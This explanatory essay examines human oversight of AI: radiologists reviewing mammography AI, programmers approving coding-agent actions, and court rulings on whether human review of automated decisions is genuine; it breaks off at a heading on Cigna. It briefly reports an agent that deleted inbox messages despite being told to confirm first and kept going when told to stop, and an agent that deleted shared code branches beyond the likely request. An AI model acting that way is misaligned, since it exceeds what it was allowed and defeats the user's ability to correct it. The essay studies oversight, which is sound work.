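Breast screening is the best-measured case of an expert judging each output of an AI system before it takes effect. Tumours that radiologists overlook often turn up in patients' records within two years, so screening programmes know a lot about their radiologists' mistakes, whereas armies seldom publish how often the people who approve targets are wrong. The radiologist examines mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. If software has already scored the images, the radiologist also decides whether to accept the score.

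European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every examination, so that one can find cancers the other misses. The work is repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists, so programmes have a strong reason to let software do some of the reading.

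### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to either AI-supported screening or the usual double reading without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that sixteen radiologists read the examinations, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's examinations to read.

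In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, both in their worklist and next to the images. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but these marks were hidden until the radiologist switched them on, which radiologists were instructed to do at the end of their reading. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they were supposed to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They could also send difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

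The radiologist approved each recall, but not the decision to do without a second reader, which followed automatically from the score. The people who chose the cut-off set the policy for that decision, although a radiologist with doubts could still ask for the meeting. The software failed to process an examination 342 times, and each time the woman got the usual double reading.

Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

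| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

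Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per thousand women, with no significant rise in false positives. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers per thousand women, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be chance. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

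Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some cancers would never have harmed them. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which suggests that most of the extra tumours would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, when they were larger, and others might never have been found. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that remain inside the milk ducts.

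MASAI is strong evidence for the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how often a radiologist overruled a wrong score. In another Swedish study, Karin Dembrower and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute found that AI alone performed on a par with two radiologists, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. If the software is that good, a screening programme could get MASAI's results even if its radiologists caught few of the software's errors.

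### When the software is wrong

Real AI errors are rare, so researchers studying how readers respond to them have to plant errors or select cases where the software failed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which help doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

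| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners but still got over half the categories wrong. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but it had only five members. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done on the same 12 mammograms with no suggestion, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from the mammograms themselves.

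A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), supplied the missing comparison and used a commercial product's own mistakes. Ten readers from the British national screening programme read 60 examinations unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the AI. With no wrong suggestion to follow in these cases, the readers had relied on the absence of a mark, which is the other half of automation bias.

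On 14 normal examinations that the software had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with the AI, but still accepted most of the software's false marks. Low suspicion scores may have reassured the readers. In one example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three spots on a normal mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked a false positive without the AI, and two did so with it.

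Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the AI than without it, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. This difference is too small to show whether they never looked at the tumours or looked and dismissed them. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the flags are right, but makes it easier to miss a tumour elsewhere.

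These experiments contain far more disease and software errors than a clinic does. In Taib and colleagues' set, 40 of the 60 examinations showed cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rarer. If the same is true of software errors, a reader who sees one wrong output in a hundred may catch a smaller share of them than a laboratory reader who sees one in three.

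### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious remedy is to have radiologists commit to an answer before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category and had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. The article also lists remedies, including an unaided first reading, a written record of the radiologist's impression, and training on cases where humans and AI disagree.

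Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the unaided first judgement directly, using heart sounds instead of mammograms. The 48 participants, all doctors or final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The researchers told everyone the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the experiment fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

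The participants' accuracy fell too, from 81% to 58%, and judging before they saw the AI's answer did not prevent it. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided answers of the group that judged first stayed about as accurate as before, so they lost accuracy by revising. The AI was wrong every time in that block and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who had worked this out could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked whether anything had changed.

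Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the system. The experiment is a limited test for radiology. The decline was unusually steep, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. Apart from the recording, participants knew only the patient's age group and sex and where on the body it was made, which is less than a doctor usually knows. The result is still a reason not to assume that people will keep their independent first judgement after seeing the AI's answer.

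A clinic could make better use of that first judgement by keeping it and having a second person look at the case if the software disagrees. That way, the reader can't talk himself out of a correct answer. The clinic could also warn readers that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports benefits from warnings, but its participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, so it is uncertain how warnings would affect a radiologist in his tenth year of using the same software.

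### Hits, false alarms and signal detection

A radiologist who is told to "be more careful" might get better at distinguishing right AI outputs from wrong ones, or might just object more often. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these two effects with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present.

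Suppose that every output gives a reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs usually look worse than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so she has to pick a point above which she will object. How far apart the groups are for her is her sensitivity to errors. Where she puts the point is her response bias. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the share of cancers found, which is a hit rate and depends on both.) If the impressions in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread, sensitivity in the psychologists' sense is

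d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero, however often she objects.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% catches 70 of the 100 errors, but also overrides 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs. She is fairly good at the job, with a d′ of about 2.2, yet only about one in eight of her 565 objections is justified.

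Without her, 100 outputs would have been wrong. If every override replaces the output with its opposite, 525 are wrong with her, so she has made the process less accurate. She may still be worth having, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. Her review does more good than harm if a missed error is more than about seven times as harmful as a needless override (495 divided by 70). Her review is also easier to justify if an objection only sends the case to someone else for a second look, as a doubtful mammogram goes to a consensus meeting.

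If the hit rate falls to 30%, a drop about as large as the one Taib and colleagues measured on cancers the software had missed, the reviewer catches 30 errors and misses 70. If she still overrides 495 correct outputs, her d′ falls to about 1.1, and her review does more good than harm only when a missed error is more than 16 times as harmful as a needless override. But the hit rate could also fall because she trusts the system more and objects only when she is almost certain. With her original d′ of 2.2, a 30% hit rate implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.35%, or some 35 needless overrides.

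In both cases 70 errors get through, but the remedies differ. If the reviewer has become reluctant to object, encouragement or a different rule about when to object may be enough. But if she can no longer tell wrong outputs from correct ones, she needs better information, more time or training, and encouraging her to object more will mostly add false alarms. A hospital can't tell which problem it has if it measures only how many errors its readers catch.

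Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs. A biopsy can usually show whether a reader was right to recall a woman after a mammogram, but there is no such test for unfairness, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and false alarms. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant because of a long gap in her employment. A reviewer who thinks fairness means applying the same rule to everyone will accept the rejection, while one who objects to rules that disadvantage mothers will flag it. Each may be very sensitive to unfairness by her own standard but have a poor hit rate by the other's.

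### Why a second reader has to be independent

Screening programmes pay for two radiologists because two people are unlikely to overlook the same tumour, but this depends on their errors being independent. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers, and the programme recalls a woman if either reader objects. If their errors are independent, the second reader misses 20% of the cancers that the first one missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second reader copies the first, the pair still misses 20%, the same as one reader alone.

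Real pairs fall in between, even when neither reader sees the other's answer, because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to spot. Double reading found 73.8% of cancers in MASAI's control group, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites about 70% for the German programme. These figures understate what the readers could do with the images they had, because some of the remaining tumours were probably invisible or did not yet exist at screening. They still show that a real programme can fall far short of the 96% in the simple calculation.

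A second independent reader also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy women and their errors are independent, at least one reader will flag 9.75% of healthy women. That is a reason to send disagreements to a consensus meeting instead of recalling every woman whom either reader flags.

A radiologist who can see the AI's score is less independent of it than one who cannot. Taib and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the cost. On cancers that the software had missed, the median reader missed 29% unaided and 61% with the AI. Imagine software that misses 20% of cancers, and a reader who catches every cancer that it flags. Together they would miss about 6% if the reader worked unaided and about 12% if he saw the AI's output first. (The cases in that experiment were not typical, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

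Dembrower's study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept automation bias out of the first readings by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists. The AI acted as an independent third reader, and any examination it scored above a set risk level went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. The radiologists therefore couldn't use the AI's marks to find a small tumour they had overlooked, as MASAI's readers could. Hiding the AI's results makes more sense when the reader's main job is to catch the software's errors, but a screening programme that needs to find as many cancers as possible with few staff has more reason to show them.

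### Human-AI teams outside radiology

The same difference between helping a person and checking a machine appears in other fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In over 95% of the set-ups, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

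The combination of a person and an AI beat both when the person was better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research group's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI. If so, human review is least effective at improving average accuracy where the AI is most capable. Average accuracy is a poor measure of rare, serious errors, which are often the reason for having a reviewer.

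These experiments are now old, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. Newer evidence does not support the hope that the problem was going away. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the comparison with the better of the two, and AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. The agreement with the 2024 result makes a gross error less likely, though both analyses come from the same team.

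Dratsch suggested showing readers the AI's confidence and teaching them how it reasons. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found a possible reason. Only ten included a condition in which participants were told whether their answers were right. When participants got explanations without this feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.31. When they got both, the combinations did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

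Radiologists get poor feedback on their decisions in ordinary screening. When they recall a woman, more tests show fairly soon whether she has cancer, but if they clear a woman who has it, nobody may know for a year or two, and they may never hear of it unless the hospital sends the case back to them. They therefore learn much faster about their false alarms than about their misses. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice that an AI system has begun to fail, because they can monitor its results across thousands of patients.

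## Programmers who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to a program that can run commands and change files on a computer. The model only produces text, and the program carries out the parts that request an action. A radiologist who reads scans with AI gives one verdict on each examination, but a programmer who uses a coding agent may have to decide dozens or hundreds of times a day whether to allow an action that takes effect as soon as she agrees.

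Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why the tests for a website are failing. The model first writes a plan, then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the program to do something, such as open a file. The program opens the file and adds its contents to the text the model works from. The model's next tool call might change a line in the file, and the one after that might run the tests again. The cycle continues until the model reports that the task is done.

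After the model makes a tool call, the program shows the user the requested action in a permission prompt and waits for her to allow or refuse it, which makes her an approver. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval of every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

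For a programmer to approve an agent's actions before they happen, the program running the agent has to make it wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Unlike a permission prompt, her plain-language instruction did not hold each action back until she approved it.

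### What the approver sees

An approval prompt usually shows the command, which is enough when the command is short and does one thing. But if the command runs a script called "cleanup", the prompt shows only the script's name, while the effect depends on the contents of a file that the agent may have written twenty steps earlier. A command that deletes every file matching a pattern also looks the same whether the pattern matches three files or three thousand.

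The programmer also sees only one step at a time. Opening a settings file, copying a line from it and sending a request to an outside server are each routine, but together they could leak a password. Such effects may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a careful review of it could miss them.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people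 something concrete to check. The figures are self-reported, so the true rates could be higher.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as outputs, changes and logs, and were less sure how an agent made its decisions or used their data. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach. A programmer who can only choose "allow" or "deny" can't tell the agent what was wrong, and is doing what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring.

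### What Anthropic's figures show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier company post gave a figure of 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it published the newer one to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which has been the default for new sessions on several of its plans since August 2026.

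An approval rate alone can't show whether users missed errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. One programmer refuses all ten, plus another 20 because she would prefer a different method, so she approves 97%. A second programmer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but she will probably let all ten harmful ones through.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out what people miss when approving commands. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

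The testers were in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk, and may have been less careful than they would be at work. The drop over a session may have more than one cause, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Without the testers' false-alarm rate, the result can't show whether they had become worse at recognising a dangerous command or just less willing to stop. Still, even 17% is a very low hit rate for commands that were meant to be obvious.

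Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that use of full automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more, according to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

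People may turn approval prompts off because they get tired of them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered any command that runs a Python script. A Python script can delete files or send data, so a user with such a rule has become a policy-setter who allows nearly everything.

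The other reading is that experienced users make a reasoned move from approving to monitoring. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let the agent work alone for longer but step in more often when something looks unusual. Anthropic's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift may be users setting up the tool to suit themselves. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions, so they are not merely clicking through everything.

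The interruption rate is weaker evidence for this reading than it looks. Users who no longer get prompts have to interrupt to object, so some of the increase may be interruptions replacing refusals they would have made at a prompt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards, and when prompts did appear, they more often approved them without close review. Each reading is probably true of some users, but the published figures don't show how many.

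Even an attentive programmer has little time to monitor a turn, the stretch of work that Claude Code does before it hands back to the user. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, so a programmer who looks away for a minute will often return after it has ended, as a delayed observer.

### Experiments on people who supervise agents

Other researchers have tested how well people catch an agent's errors when they have more information than a command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people working with a coding agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. Yan had people without a software background supervise a personal assistant through a simulated day.

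| Study | Participants | Their task | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Approve commands during coding | One dangerous command each | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with at least basic Python | Hand over code that an agent wrote | Two hidden defects each | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 employees of a technology firm | Judge an agent's answers | Six wrong answers out of nine | 39% to 65%, depending on the display |
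| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | Approve every action of an assistant | Seven of 18 actions went beyond the task | 59.6% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the errors differed so much. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, such as reading the user's private messages, and only had to notice that nobody had asked for it. Some may have noticed but not minded. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 12 let it read private messages. Yan counts both as going beyond the task, so the 59.6% partly measures what people were happy to allow.

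The coding study had clearer right and wrong answers. Each participant completed six short Python tasks. In two of them the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed basic checks, and in two it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

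The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reading finds more errors. Skill mattered, as it did for Dratsch's radiologists. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

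A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, people using an agent that is usually right will seldom be in this more careful state. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results from the first. The improvement could be due to practice or to the sort of feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments on human-AI teams.

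Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested ways to display an agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is especially risky with agents because a sensible sequence of steps can contain a single error. For example, an agent comparing aquarium ticket prices often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of the affected participants noticed.

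The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on 12 people. The interface helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested manipulative web designs such as hidden terms and pre-selected options. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. However, they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page, just as radiologists focused on the areas that software had flagged.

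### Who could have saved the deleted branches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of agents' mistakes. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code that can exist both on a programmer's own computer and on her team's shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

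Anthropic does not say whether anyone approved the command. An approver could have refused it, but she would have had to notice that it referred to the server and work out which branches the pattern matched. The previous step, listing the branches, was harmless and would have given her no reason for suspicion. A real-time monitor would have had to interrupt between the listing and the deletion, which may have been seconds apart.

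A policy-setter had a better chance of preventing the deletion. The team could have set the server to refuse any agent's request to delete a branch. This would have worked with nobody watching, though it would have been somewhat inconvenient when an agent had a good reason to delete one. Programmers usually keep copies of shared branches on their own computers, so a delayed observer might have restored the branch, but only if someone noticed the loss while a copy still existed. An external auditor might later have asked why agents had permission to delete shared work at all.

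Experienced developers already combine several of these roles. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 of them and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of respondents logged or audited the agent's actions, which suggests that developers' reviews rarely cover those actions.

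### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a company with 100 programmers wants a person to approve everything its agents do. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, note that long tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes. At 20 minutes a task, that is 90 actions an hour. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, by Anthropic's count, so 100 programmers with one agent each would produce

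100 × 20 × 90 = 180,000 actions a week.

This count overstates the number of approvals by including every step, since reading a file normally needs no approval. It also understates the number for the many programmers who run several agents at once.

The number of reviewers then depends on how long each action takes to judge. Participants in Yan's study who approved everything took 142 seconds for 18 actions, or about eight seconds each, but they had plain descriptions and nothing to look up. A reviewer who has to read a script might need a minute. The table assumes a 40-hour week, 2% irreversible actions and one plan per 20-minute task.

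| What a person approves | Number a week | Time for each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, at a glance | 180,000 | 8 seconds | 10 |
| Every action, with a short check | 180,000 | 1 minute | 75 |
| Irreversible actions only | 3,600 | 5 minutes | 7.5 |
| The plan for each task | 6,000 | 2 minutes | 5 |

Programmers usually approve the agent's actions themselves, which gives each of them 1,800 prompts a week. Answering them takes four hours at eight seconds per prompt, but 30 hours at a minute per prompt. That is longer than the agent itself works, and the programmer might as well have written the code herself. A company that requires approval of every action is therefore likely to get eight-second approvals, whatever its policy.

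### Approving everything, irreversible actions or a plan

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automatic reviewer that they couldn't inspect or control very much.

Approving only irreversible actions takes fewer reviewers than glancing at everything and gives them nearly 40 times as long for each decision. Most code edits don't need approval because programmers can restore earlier versions. However, deciding in advance which actions are irreversible is difficult. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by their consequences, such as deleting something or spending money, and simulated a ban on each type of action. The bans failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. Sending the doubtful cases to a person reduced this to 11%.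 Some actions also look reversible when they aren't. For example, a password sent outside the company can't be taken back.

A gate on irreversible actions also does little about the problems that most often make developers step in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding can waste an afternoon without triggering the gate, although the programmer can usually undo the result.

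Letting users decide when the assistant should ask did not appear to make them more careful in Yan's study. A third group of 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until a prompt appeared. They then approved 67% of the prompts for actions beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Their rules and refusals together blocked 97 of 245 such actions. Yan assigned some late recruits to this group without randomising, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

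A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in the programmer's own terms, which may be why users reject so many more plans than actions. But a plan can be convincing and wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights. Taking part in planning and execution helped them fix some errors, but plausible plans could lead them to trust a wrong result, and on some tasks their changes made the plan worse. The agent used an older model. A newer one would probably write better plans, but its wrong plans would probably also be more convincing.

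Plans also leave out whatever the agent discovers while carrying them out. Zhou and colleagues added checks in the middle of a task, at points chosen to minimise the total time spent on checking and redoing work. Their 48 participants finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, because they caught errors before later steps had built on them, and 81% preferred the mid-task checks. But a schedule designed to save time won't necessarily put a check just before the most dangerous step.

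In the case of the deleted branches, a plan that read "delete old branches" would only have repeated the user's ambiguous request. She would have been much more likely to notice the misunderstanding if a prompt just before the deletion had listed every branch to be deleted from the shared server.

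## What the law counts as human involvement in a decision

When a company uses software to suspend a driver or reject a patient's insurance claim, the harm falls on someone outside the company, whereas a programmer who approves a command without reading it mostly puts her own work at risk. Some laws give the person harmed extra rights if no human took part in the decision. This gives the company a reason to involve a human, and courts and regulators have to decide how much that human must do.

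### The drivers who lost their Uber accounts

Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after the ride-hailing company Uber ended their access to its app. They wanted to know the logic behind the decisions, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to learn when a decision is automated. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), Uber replied that its "Operational Risk team" had made the decisions. The lower court sided with Uber on this point in 2021 and did not accept that the suspensions had happened without human input, according to Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*.

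In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Software had flagged the drivers for possible fraud, and two members of the risk team had then decided their cases under internal protocols (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*). The team worked in Krakow, and Uber gave the court no examples or numbers of genuine reviews (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The court found that the reviews were only a symbolic act (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

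A decision can therefore count as automated even when two people approved it. BDK Advokati, a law firm, takes the ruling to mean that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber's problem was partly a lack of evidence, because the drivers could not see how its risk team worked and Uber did not show the court. A log of the flags that reviewers rejected, with their reasons, would have helped Uber more than a rejection rate alone.

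The three drivers won a right to information. Uber had invoked trade secrets, but the court held that these did not justify withholding everything. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied, and Eurofound records a penalty of €584,000 plus €4,000 for each further day. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary for Dutch lawyers, Metikoš (2023) expects the rulings to matter a great deal for the disputed "right to an explanation" in European law.

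The court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day, and press reports often treat the cases together. But only one of the three cases, which involved Uber, was about dismissals (Lomas, 2023, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*). According to WageIndicator, the drivers in the Ola case wanted data such as their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile". The court treated several routine processes on the two platforms as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating prices.

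A company can have two people review a deactivation, but it can hardly have someone approve each ride offer while a passenger waits. A Dutch foundation has since brought a collective claim alleging that Uber unlawfully sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. If the court agrees, adding a reviewer will not be a practical remedy, and Uber will need one of the law's exceptions or a different process.

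In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the company's largest penalty over driver accounts, for decisions that no human reviewed. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and when they blocked drivers with low customer ratings, either temporarily or permanently. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

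### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

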